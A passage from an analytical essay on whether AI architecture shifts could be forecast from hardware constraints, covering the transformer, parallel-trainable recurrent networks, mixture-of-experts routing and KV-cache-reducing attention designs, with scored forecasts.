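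The closest earlier claim for attention alone came from work on a smaller task. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) built a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Without recurrence or convolution, it used attention to match words between the two sentences, compared the matched pieces, and added up the results. A version that also used attention within each sentence was right in 86.8% of cases with 582,000 parameters, while the best earlier model had reached 86.3% with 3.4 million. Parikh and colleagues made the same argument about computation that Vaswani and colleagues would make a year later, comparing sentence length with model width. Their sentences had fewer than 80 words, while recent LSTM models had widths of at least 300.

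Parikh and colleagues wrote that comparing pairs of words mattered more than representing whole sentences "at least for this task". They did not extend this conclusion to translation, where word order matters much more, or to a model that writes text. The basic version of their model ignored word order.

### Translation scores and training time

The transformer clearly outperformed its rivals on the standard tests of translation from English into German and French. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches human translations, and a higher score is better. The figures come from Vaswani and colleagues, who report no French score or training compute for ByteNet.

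| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Training FLOPs, German | Training FLOPs, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| GNMT with reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with a mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
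| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model took 12 hours to train on eight P100 GPUs, and the big model took three and a half days. ConvS2S took 18.5 days on one older GPU for German and about 37 days on eight for French. The FLOP figures adjust only roughly for the different chips, because they multiply training time by the number of GPUs and an estimated speed for each type, and so count idle time as computation.

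For German, the base transformer beat ConvS2S by about 2 points with a third of the computation. The big model added another point but used more than twice as much computation as ConvS2S. For French, the base model scored below every rival in the table that has a French result. *Attention Is All You Need* reports two French scores for the big model, 41.8 in the abstract and 41.0 in the text. The abstract in the conference listing has 41.1 for French and 27.5 for German. On the lower French scores, the big model beat every individual model but not the best combination of several models. Its German lead holds with either the paper's score or the listing's.

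### How the Google team arrived at the design

According to the paper's contribution note, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test it. He was one of four people who developed the 2016 sentence-comparison model, so he had already seen attention work alone on a small task. *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* describes early English–German prototypes and a hallway conversation between Uszkoreit and Ashish Vaswani, which their colleague Noam Shazeer overheard.

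Two of the people best placed to foresee the transformer had published work on alternatives to it within a year or so of joining the project. Shazeer had led the work on the LSTM with a mixture of experts that appears in the table above. Łukasz Kaiser had co-written *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, a 2016 paper about a network built from convolutions.

Vaswani and colleagues also had a technical reason for doubt. Self-attention averages over many positions, and they expected this to blur the information from individual words. They countered it with multi-head attention, which runs several smaller attention operations in parallel so that each can pick out something different. In their tests, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and 32 heads also did worse than 8 or 16. They kept the amount of computation constant across these versions, so hardware was not a reason to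 prefer one over another.

Hardware decided how the transformer scores a query against a key. Researchers were using two methods, a small neural network (additive attention) and a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. In theory the two need about the same amount of computation. In practice the dot product was much faster, because chips run matrix multiplication efficiently, but it performed worse when keys were long. The team attributed this to the size of the scores. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has a variance of d_k, the length of the key. With d_k = 64, typical scores are around 8 in size, large enough for one word to take almost all the weight and for learning to stall. Dividing the scores by √64 = 8 brings the variance back to 1. This correction, the √d_k in the formula, came from statistics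 rather than from hardware.

The inventors' published expectations were also modest compared with what followed. Vaswani and colleagues had tested the transformer on parsing (identifying the grammatical structure of a sentence) and planned to apply it to images, audio and video. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) called the architecture particularly well suited to language understanding and mentioned work on images and video. Neither publication describes a single model that learns from general text and handles many tasks, the use that made the transformer famous.

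The step to relying mainly on attention was harder than later writers made it look. In 2016, teams at DeepMind, Salesforce and Facebook had the same attention mechanism available but investigated other approaches. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages* (2024) nevertheless calls it "a natural line of investigation" to ask whether attention could do most of the translating by itself.

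### Did the transformer win a hardware lottery?

The transformer won what Hooker calls a hardware lottery if it succeeded because it suited the chips of its time and not because it was the better design. It clearly suited those chips. Uszkoreit listed a much better fit for modern machine-learning hardware among its advantages over recurrent networks.

It is much harder to establish whether the transformer was also the better design, because that requires knowing how its rivals would have done on different chips, which Hooker concedes is hard to model. ByteNet and ConvS2S offer a partial comparison because they also ran in parallel on GPUs. Hardware fit can explain why recurrent networks lost ground to all three newer designs, but not why self-attention beat convolutions. Self-attention's shorter paths between words are one plausible reason, and they would help on any chip. For French, ConvS2S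 had an effective context of only 25 words on the target side, whereas self-attention could reach any earlier word in one step.

Hooker's clearest recent example of a loser is the capsule network, a computer vision design intended to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors, but its unusual operations are very slow on GPUs and TPUs. Chip designers have little reason to fix this. A chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so they optimise for models that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that hardware built for transformers may lead researchers to neglect alternatives that could be better in the long run.

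Because of this feedback, how well chips suit transformers today is poor evidence of how well they suited them in 2017. Chip designers have since had years to adapt their designs to transformers. The GPUs of 2017 favoured large matrix multiplications in general, so several architectures could still have become dominant.

### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

It later turned out that recurrent networks could meet the same constraint with a small change. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, took the LSTM of 1997 and the GRU, a simpler recurrent network from 2014, and removed the parts that forced serial training. A GRU updates its state by

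h(t) = (1 − z(t)) × h(t − 1) + z(t) × c(t)

where c(t) is a candidate for the new state and z(t), the gate, determines how much of the old state to replace. In the original GRU, both z(t) and c(t) depend on h(t − 1). Feng and colleagues made them depend only on the current input, so the network can compute all of them in advance. Each update then has the form

h(t) = a(t) × h(t − 1) + b(t)

with a(t) and b(t) already available. Two such updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

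h(2) = a(2) × a(1) × h(0) + a(2) × b(1) + b(2)

A chip can therefore merge pairs of neighbouring steps all at once, then merge neighbouring results the same way, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, can cover 512 tokens in 9 rounds instead of 512 steps. Feng and colleagues called the simplified networks minGRU and minLSTM.

With 512 tokens, minGRU completed a training step 175 times as fast as the GRU, and minLSTM 235 times as fast as the LSTM. With 4,096 tokens, both ratios exceeded 1,300. A laboratory would have seen smaller gains in practice, because the researchers wrote all four networks in plain code to compare the designs fairly, without the optimised GPU routines normally used for LSTMs. Against such routines, the quasi-recurrent layer of 2016 was only 3.7 times as fast at the same batch size and length. The scan also needs about 88% more memory.

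The drawback of the change is that a gate can no longer use the network's memory of earlier tokens. On a task that requires remembering selected tokens and ignoring the rest, a single minGRU layer had only 37% accuracy. Three layers reached 99.5%, since the later layers receive inputs that already contain information about earlier tokens. When predicting Shakespeare's text character by character, minGRU reached almost the same error as a transformer (1.548 against 1.547) in 575 training steps, compared with the transformer's 2,000.

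None of this shows that recurrent networks would have matched the transformer in large language models. Shakespeare's works are a tiny dataset, and Feng and colleagues used older GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory, which prevented large experiments. Short tests may also fail to reveal the drawbacks of a fixed-size state. Feng and colleagues still expect the results to hold at larger scale because their networks resemble other recent recurrent designs, including state-space models such as Mamba.

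The result does show that a recurrent solution was possible on the chips of 2016. Guy Blelloch had described the parallel scan in 1990. The simplest quasi-recurrent network, if its convolutions look at one token at a time, has the same update as minGRU except for a function that keeps the candidate between −1 and 1. Bradbury and colleagues published that design seven months before the transformer. They computed the recurrence step by step because it already took little time. In 2018, Martin and Cundy showed that a scan could train such networks in parallel. An engineer who reasoned only from the serial bottleneck could have made as good a case for this approach as for self-attention.

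### Score

The list of requirements that Kalchbrenner and colleagues published with ByteNet in October 2016 is the best candidate for scoring as a forecast. Even scoring it is generous, because they were proposing a design for a system they were building, not making a dated forecast.

| Point | What the 2016 proposal contained | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Recurrent networks cannot run in parallel along a text | 1 |
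| Direction | Parallel layers with short paths, which builders adopted, and running time in proportion to length, which they did not | ½ |
| Design | Stacked convolutions | 0 |
| Date | None | 0 |
| Effect on capability | No forecast of general language models | 0 |

The total score is 1½ out of 5. Adding the attention-only model of Parikh and colleagues would earn some credit for the design, but in 2016 only someone who already knew the outcome would have had good reason to combine those two papers and set aside the other proposals.

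## Mixture of experts: a foreseen design that took years to spread

In 2017 the transformer beat an LSTM with a mixture of experts, as the translation results above show. But developers now build mixtures of experts into many of the largest transformers. Engineers had the design and the economic argument for it years before most leading models used it, so this case is mainly about timing.

### How routing works

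In a mixture of experts, several parallel sub-networks, called experts, replace the feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters in a transformer layer. A router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a large example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token (DeepSeek, 2024).

The router in DeepSeek-V3 compares the list of numbers that represents the token, u, with a learned list e(i) for each of 256 experts:

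s(i) = sigmoid(u · e(i))

The dot product is large when the two lists match, and the sigmoid function converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight, which gives weights g(i) that add up to one. If it selected only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. The layer then computes

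output = u + shared expert(u) + sum of g(i) × expert i(u)

The shared expert processes every token, probably so that the others don't each have to learn the same common patterns. The remaining 248 experts do nothing for this token. In his inventory of open models, Sebastian Raschka notes that all but the first three of the model's 61 layers work this way. (Pope's recollection of 32 active experts was therefore wrong.)

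Each token uses 3.5% of the experts (nine of 257) but 5.5% of the parameters (37 of 671 billion), because every token also uses attention and other shared parts. These percentages imply that the experts hold about 657 billion parameters and everything else about 14 billion.

DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion FLOPs per token, at 2 FLOPs per active parameter. A dense model of the same size would need 1,342 billion because it uses all its parameters for every token. Routing makes economic sense because computation depends on the active parameters, but the model can store knowledge in all of them.

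The part about knowledge is only roughly true. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) compared a mixture of 395 billion parameters with T5-XXL, a dense Google model of 11 billion that does the same computation per token. The mixture did better on three tests of factual knowledge, including TriviaQA (47.5 against 42.9). On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the mixture scored 87.5 against 89.3, though it had trained on only about half as much text. A larger mixture of 1.6 trillion parameters, which did far less computation per token, was worse at reading comprehension than the smaller one (87.7 against 89.6), so extra parameters evidently don't replace computation on every task.

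### What routing costs

The chips must hold every expert, so DeepSeek-V3 occupies 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, though each token uses only 37 gigabytes.

A model of this size must be spread over many chips, and in every routed layer each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, warned that a GPU cluster's arithmetic capacity may be thousands of times its network capacity. They calculated that the arithmetic an expert does per number sent or received is proportional to the width of its hidden layer, so narrower experts need more traffic for the same work. The experts in DeepSeek-V3 have a hidden width of 2,048, compared with 8,192 in Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so by this rule they need about four times as much traffic per unit of arithmetic. DeepSeek wrote its own communication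 code and scheduled transfers to run during computation, which hid nearly all of the delay.

The router also has to keep the experts evenly busy. Left alone, it tends to favour a few experts, which then learn faster and attract still more tokens. Fedus and colleagues limited how many tokens each expert could accept:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert accepts up to 160 tokens. Tokens over that limit skip the experts in that layer and continue unchanged. Fedus and colleagues also added a penalty to the training objective for uneven use of the experts, which kept the share of skipped tokens below about 1%.

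Too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek therefore relies mainly on an adjustable number b(i) for each expert. The router ranks experts by s(i) + b(i), and after each training step the system lowers b(i) for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The weights g(i) still come from s(i) alone, so the adjustment changes which experts a token uses without distorting their weights.

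These overheads can cancel much of the theoretical saving. In a test by Fedus and colleagues on identical hardware, a mixture processed 1,000 examples per second, while a dense model with the same FLOPs per token processed 1,600. But the mixture reached a set quality level in 63 hours, while a larger dense model took 131.

### From 1991 to Google's forecast

Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. Early mixtures ran every expert and blended the results, so they saved no computation. Between 2013 and 2015 several groups proposed switching off parts of a network for each input, but Shazeer and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet shown large gains from this. They blamed, among other things, slow connections between devices and the small batches each expert receives when a batch is split among many experts.

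Shazeer and colleagues placed their own mixture between two LSTM layers, and its largest version had 137 billion parameters. On a standard test of predicting news text, a version with 4.3 billion parameters used 6% of the computation of the best earlier model and had slightly lower perplexity (34.1 against 34.7). Another version, which used about as much computation as the earlier model, reached 28.0. They aimed for a trillion parameters and expected to get there just by adding hardware.

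Google researchers moved the mixture into the transformer in 2018 and used it in 2020 for GShard, a system that translates 100 languages. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* described a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so Shazeer, who co-wrote both papers, reached his goal within four years. In 2017 he and his colleagues had conjectured that the router could learn only if each token used at least two experts, but the 2021 model worked well with one.

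Google's company essay *Introducing Pathways* then made the forecast that this case tests. It argues that most models use too much computation because they activate the whole network however simple the task, and it predicts that future models will be "sparse and efficient". SiliconANGLE's *Google developing 'next-generation' AI capable of learning millions of tasks* (2021) identifies the writer as Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, and dates the essay to 28 October 2021. Dean also expected a single model to handle thousands or millions of tasks and to combine text, images and speech.

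As evidence, Dean wrote that GShard and the Switch Transformer used less than a tenth of the energy of dense models of similar size. This comparison overstates routing's advantage, because a dense model can match the quality of a mixture-of-experts model with far fewer parameters.

The essay was a plan as well as a forecast. Dean led the research division where Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer worked, and Google designs its own chips. In *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dwarkesh Patel later described Pathways as a grand plan in which hardware and algorithms would improve each other. Dean's forecast, like Altman's about memory, is therefore a weaker test of what outsiders can predict.

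### Why leading models stayed dense

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was dense, and so was PaLM, which Google released in 2022, the year after Dean's essay. Google trained PaLM on software called Pathways, so it had built part of the plan's infrastructure before it adopted the sparse design in its leading language model.

Fedus and colleagues gave several reasons why few developers used mixtures. Dense models kept improving as they grew, partly because developers had adapted chips and software to them, so developers had little reason to try something harder. Mixtures were more complicated, needed more communication between chips and were difficult to train. The researchers' own 395-billion-parameter mixture was sometimes unstable, and they stopped training it early. It predicted text better than T5-XXL but did not do better on every later task. These reasons plausibly apply to GPT-3 and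 PaLM too, but they come from researchers who were promoting an alternative and do not document either team's decision.

### A forecast that routing would stop helping

In February 2022, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law that implied a limit to routing, in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They trained 168 models on 130 billion tokens each. They started from six dense designs with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and replaced every second feed-forward network with 2 to 512 experts. Each token normally used one expert per routed layer, so the size of the dense design, N, was also the number of active parameters.

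Routing helped at every size, but less in larger models. With the best routing method, 64 experts reduced the prediction error by about 14% at 15 million parameters and 8% at 1.3 billion, according to the fitted curves. In its simplest form, the law that describes this is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

where L is the error and E the number of experts. The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c log N. Because b is negative and c positive, the benefit shrinks as N grows and disappears at

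N = 10^(−b ÷ c)

In the final version of the law, the effect of E also levels off at low and high values of E. The table compares the cutoffs that Clark and colleagues published with those calculated from their coefficients, which are printed to three decimal places.

| Routing method | b | c | Published cutoff | Cutoff from printed coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router with even assignment | −0.108 | 0.009 | 937 billion | 1,000 billion |
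| Router trained by reinforcement learning | −0.126 | 0.012 | 85 billion | 32 billion |
| Fixed rule based on the token | −0.136 | 0.012 | 83 billion | 215 billion |

Rounding alone moves two of the three cutoffs by a factor of more than two, because their formula has a ratio of two small estimates in an exponent. Clark and colleagues warned that an error in the second decimal place of b would shift the answer by orders of magnitude, and that the cutoffs held only for 130 billion tokens and should rise with more data. They also trained one model with 7 billion active parameters, and routing still clearly helped. They recommended routing for any model of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the range they had tested, and hoped their results would speed up its adoption.

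### The correction and its own weak points

Two years later, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that the limit came from two things Clark and colleagues had held fixed, the length of training and the size of each expert. They ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. The experts held 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary feed-forward network, and the researchers varied how finely they divided them. They defined

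granularity G = width of an ordinary feed-forward network ÷ width of one expert

At G = 4, each expert is a quarter of the usual size and each token uses four of them, so the number of active parameters stays the same. Smaller experts allow more combinations. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of texts on three topics in three languages. Routing each text to one expert requires nine experts, one for each pairing, while routing it to two requires only six, three for topics and three for languages. DeepSeek-V3 can choose its eight experts in about 400 trillion ways.

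Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law

L = c + (g ÷ G^γ + a) ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

in which N now means total parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. They concluded that a mixture trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much, and that the saving exceeds 40 times beyond 10²⁵ FLOPs. The best granularity also rises with the budget, from 8 for their smallest example to 64 for the largest. On this account the benefit of routing grows with scale, the opposite of what the earlier law implied.

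They explain the earlier result by arguing that mixtures need longer training than dense models, so if N grows while D stays fixed, both become undertrained and the dense model eventually does better. But their own coefficients don't produce this crossover. For 130 billion tokens and a trillion active parameters, the formula gives an error of about 1.73 for a mixture with ordinary-sized experts and 2.01 for a dense model. The mixture also has the lower error at any larger size. The new experiments are good evidence that finer experts help, but they don't establish why Clark and colleagues found a limit.

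The fortyfold figure also rests on a long extrapolation. By the researchers' formula for parameter counts, a mixture with 3.7 billion parameters has about 86 million active ones, so training it on 130 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The twentyfold saving applies to a budget close to that, but the fortyfold saving applies to budgets more than 100,000 times larger. Krajewski and colleagues also counted only FLOPs, although they note that finer experts can increase communication. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) shows in a table that the law of Krajewski and colleagues has no separate variable for the number of active parameters, and that the law of Clark and colleagues lacks both that variable and one for the amount of data.

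Released models have not settled the matter. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, fewer than any of the three published cutoffs, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, 114 times as many as Clark and colleagues used. Its success shows that routing works well at that size, which is consistent with their law. The outside estimate of 1.3 trillion active parameters would put Claude Mythos 5 above all three cutoffs, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

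### Adoption after 2023

The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in late 2023. DeepSeek followed with V2 in May 2024, which *Assembly of Experts* (2025) calls the strongest open mixture-of-experts model of its time, and with V3 that December. Raschka describes a marked rise in the design's use in 2025, when Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba adopted it for Llama 4 and the largest Qwen3 models. Many of the other models in his inventory, which he updated in April 2026, also use it.

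| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | late 2023 | 46.7 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | about 400 billion | 17 billion | 4% |
| Qwen3, largest | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% |

Dense models remain common at smaller sizes. Alibaba released dense Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters alongside its mixture-of-experts models, and Google kept its Gemma 3 models dense. Raschka runs the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on a Mac Mini. Small desktop computers like this are often limited more by memory than by computing speed, which makes mixtures less attractive.

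The path to DeepSeek-V3 looks smooth now that the outcome is known. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it from GShard through Mixtral and concludes that the model was not a surprise, while admitting the benefit of "20/20 hindsight". The same list of dates, drawn up in 2022, would have ended with PaLM, a dense model.

### Did better-connected chips decide the timing?

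One explanation for the delay is hardware. Links within a rack are much faster than links between racks, which is why Pope favoured keeping all of a model's experts in one rack. As manufacturers connect more chips with fast links and give them more memory, larger mixtures become practical. The GB300 rack in the earlier estimate could hold about 30 copies of DeepSeek-V3.

The dates fit this explanation poorly. At two bytes per parameter, Mixtral needs about 93 gigabytes, which a single server with several GPUs can hold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in separate servers and used software to deal with the slower links between servers. By January 2021, Google had enough connected TPUs to train a mixture of 1.6 trillion parameters, but it later made PaLM dense. Better links probably affect how large and how finely divided a mixture can be more than whether developers use one.

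Easier training may explain the timing better than the idea's merit, since the results of 2017 and 2021 were already strong. Fedus and colleagues had to cut short the training of an unstable model, whereas DeepSeek reports that V3 had no irrecoverable jumps in error throughout its training. DeepSeek also published V3 and its design, and Llama 4 closely resembles V3. Developers have not said what persuaded them to adopt mixtures, so this explanation remains an inference. If it is right, a forecaster in 2021 could have calculated the savings from routing but had no comparable way to predict when someone would solve the training problems.

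### Score

The forecast to score is Dean's essay of October 2021.

| Point | What the essay contained | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Dense models spend computation and energy on parameters that a given input does not need | 1 |
| Direction | Models will activate only a small part of the network | 1 |
| Design | Learned routing, with GShard and the Switch Transformer as examples | 1 |
| Date | None | 0 |
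| Effect on capability | One model for very many tasks and several kinds of input, which arrived, though dense models achieved much of it too | ½ |

The total is 3½ out of 5. The point for design came cheaply, because Google had already built and published both examples.

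## Shrinking the memory that attention needs

A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic in a model's feed-forward networks but does not shrink the KV cache. Of the eight cases, the cache best supports forecasting from constraints. Anyone can calculate its size from a model's dimensions. A Google engineer described the bottleneck and proposed a remedy in 2019, and a modified form of that remedy is now close to standard.

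### A cache larger than the model

Take a transformer with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, in which each key and value contains 128 numbers of two bytes. In multi-head attention, the original form, every head has its own keys and values, so each token needs

2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes

or about 2.6 megabytes. A text of 131,072 tokens, roughly a novel, needs 344 gigabytes. If the model has 70 billion parameters, they take up only 140 gigabytes at the same precision.

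The cache holds keys and values but no queries, so an obvious way to shrink it is to have several query heads share one key-value head. If eight share one, the model still has 64 query heads but stores only 8 sets of keys and values, and the cache shrinks to 43 gigabytes. The GB300 rack described earlier could then hold the caches for about 490 such texts instead of 61, if it held nothing else.

The table compares four designs for this model. The latent design uses the cache dimensions of DeepSeek-V3.

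| Design | Cache bytes per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens | Attention FLOPs per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 64 key-value heads | 2,621,440 | 344 GB | 1 |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 327,680 | 43 GB | 8 |
| Multi-head latent, 576 numbers per layer | 92,160 | 12 GB | 121 |
| Multi-query, 1 key-value head | 40,960 | 5.4 GB | 64 |

The last column rises when heads share keys and values, because the chip then reuses each number it fetches across several queries. None of the four designs reaches the roughly 240 FLOPs per byte needed to keep a TPU v5e fully busy.

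### One set of keys and values for all heads

The remedy of 2019 came from Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, which begins by deriving the bottleneck. For a model of width d that writes n tokens for each of b texts in a batch, the memory reads per arithmetic operation are roughly proportional to

n ÷ d + 1 ÷ b

Chips could do arithmetic up to a hundred times as fast as they could read memory, so this sum had to be far below one. A larger batch reduces only the second term, because the first comes from the cache.

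Shazeer saw that a designer could reduce the first term by limiting the length of the text, letting the model attend to fewer positions, or no longer storing separate keys and values for each head. He chose the last and called it multi-query attention. All h heads keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values, which divides the first term by h. This required only a small change to the code, mostly deleting the letter h from a few equations. In his test model, with a width of 1,024, 8 heads and 128 tokens, the first term falls from 0.125 to 0.016.

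He tested the design on English–German translation and on predicting news text, with models of about 200 million parameters. For comparison, he cut the cache by the same factor of eight in simpler ways, using fewer heads, shorter keys and values, or both. He widened the feed-forward networks so that all versions in each test had the same number of parameters.

| Version | Numbers cached per token and layer | Translation (BLEU, higher is better) | News text (perplexity, lower is better) |
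|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head, 8 heads of 128 | 2,048 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Multi-query, 8 query heads of 128 | 256 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Multi-head, 1 head of 128 | 256 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| Multi-head, 2 heads of 64 | 256 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| Multi-head, 4 heads of 32 | 256 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Multi-head, 8 heads of 16 | 256 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

Five of the six versions have the same cache size, so the cache formula can't be used to rank their quality, but multi-query attention did clearly better than the other four. The single head of 128 stores exactly as much as multi-query attention but has only one set of queries. The seven extra sets take no space in the cache, and keeping them recovered most of the lost quality. The ranking of the other four versions also depended on the task. Eight short heads tied for last in translation but were the best of the four on news text.

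Multi-query attention also made the decoder about 12 times as fast, cutting the time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, but training speed barely changed. The cache had shrunk only eightfold, so something besides the amount of data must have contributed to the decoder's speedup.

### Why most developers waited until 2023

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM in 2022, and Shazeer was one of PaLM's many authors. But Meta's first LLaMA models, released in 2023, still had separate keys and values for every head. By lambpetros's timetable, a change that needs so little new code should have become standard within a year or two.

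Quality and stability were probably the main obstacles. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several mid-sized T5 models from scratch with multi-query attention. All of them had frequent jumps in error during pre-training and failed immediately when fine-tuned on long inputs, where a small cache helps most. Shazeer had trained his translation models on passages of 256 tokens, which were probably too short to expose the problem.

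The trade also becomes less attractive as models grow. Larger models usually have more heads, so sharing one set of keys and values is a more drastic cut. It reduces the cache by a factor of 8 in Shazeer's model but by 64 in the example above. The cache also becomes smaller relative to the parameters, because it grows with the model's width while the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. Ainslie and colleagues also note that a developer may not be able to afford to train separate models for quality and speed.

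Short texts probably weakened the incentive further. At 2,048 tokens, the cache in the example takes 5.4 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the parameters. A company serving a few short texts at a time had little reason to accept a worse model for a smaller cache.

### Sharing within groups

Ainslie and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention, a compromise that divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. It is the same as multi-query attention when there is only one group, and the same as multi-head attention when each query head has its own group.

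They also found a way to convert existing models with little extra training. They averaged the matrices that produce the keys and values within each group, then continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. For T5-XXL, this took about 600 chip-days, split across many TPU chips. The table gives the time per example and the average score on seven tasks, which included summarising, translating and answering questions.

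| Model | Seconds per example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5-XXL, multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL, multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-XXL, grouped-query with 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |

Eight groups kept nearly all the quality and most of the speed. The comparison slightly favours the converted models because they had 5% more pre-training than the multi-head model. Ainslie and colleagues warn that the standard score for summaries is flawed. They did not train a grouped-query model of this size from scratch.

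Ainslie and colleagues chose eight groups after measuring speed, but there was also a hardware reason to use several. Developers split a large model across chips, and if the model has only one key-value head, the usual method copies it onto every chip. On eight chips, eight different heads therefore take no more memory per chip than eight copies of one head. An engineer could have worked this out in 2019 without training a model. Markus Rabe arrived at grouped-query attention independently, but also in 2023, and his version is in the Google code library that Ainslie and colleagues used.

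Developers then adopted the design quickly. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Meta used it in Llama 2 70B and Mistral used it in its own model, both in 2023, and Meta kept it for Llama 3. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the design "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models. The bottleneck had been known for four years, so the main change in 2023 was that relieving it sacrificed less quality, though demand for longer texts had also grown.

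### Storing a compressed version

DeepSeek took a different approach in its V2 model of 2024. Instead of making heads share keys and values, multi-head latent attention stores a short summary from which each head can derive its own. The model multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token, u, by a learned matrix D:

c = D u

The result, called the latent, has 512 numbers in DeepSeek-V3, and all heads use the same one. Two further matrices for each head i turn it into a key and a value:

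k(i) = A(i) c and v(i) = B(i) c

If the model rebuilt every key at every step, it would lose much of the benefit. It can avoid this by rearranging the calculation of the score between a query q(i) and a key:

q(i) · (A(i) c) = (A(i)ᵀ q(i)) · c

On the right-hand side, the model transforms the query once and compares it directly with the stored latents. Similarly, for the values, it averages the latents and then applies B(i) once to the result.

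Word order complicates this, because many models mark a token's position by rotating its queries and keys through an angle that depends on the position. A rotation between the query and A(i) would require a different transformed query for each distance between tokens. DeepSeek therefore stores position separately, in 64 extra numbers that all heads share.

The cache holds 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes, per token per layer. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) compares this with storing full keys and values for all 128 of the model's heads, which would take 65,536 bytes, or 57 times as much. Llama 3 70B, which has eight key-value heads, needs 4,096 bytes.

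The drawback is more arithmetic. For every earlier token, each of the 128 heads does 576 multiplications to calculate a score and 512 to average the latents. Over 61 layers, that adds up to about 8.5 million multiplications per earlier token. After about 4,400 tokens, attention needs as much arithmetic as the model's 37 billion active parameters. The same calculation for Llama 3 70B gives about 53,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives rounded figures of 5,000 and 50,000. It concludes that arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, limits DeepSeek-V3 on long texts, which is unusual for a language model.

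Latent attention closely follows the logic of the roofline model. In DeepSeek-V3, it does about 242 FLOPs per byte it reads, almost exactly the TPU v5e's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth. DeepSeek uses Nvidia chips, but they also had spare computing capacity. An engineer could have calculated in 2019 that a design might benefit from doing more computation to read less memory.

Only experiments could establish whether 512 numbers preserve enough information for 128 heads. In DeepSeek's own tests, latent attention performed significantly better than grouped-query or multi-query attention. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those tests, though it thinks the design may have contributed to the model's quality. Raschka also thinks latent attention can preserve quality better for the same saving in memory. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes the loss of quality in grouped-query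 and multi-query attention to the parameters they remove. Latent attention keeps separate matrices for each head, so the heads can still differ.

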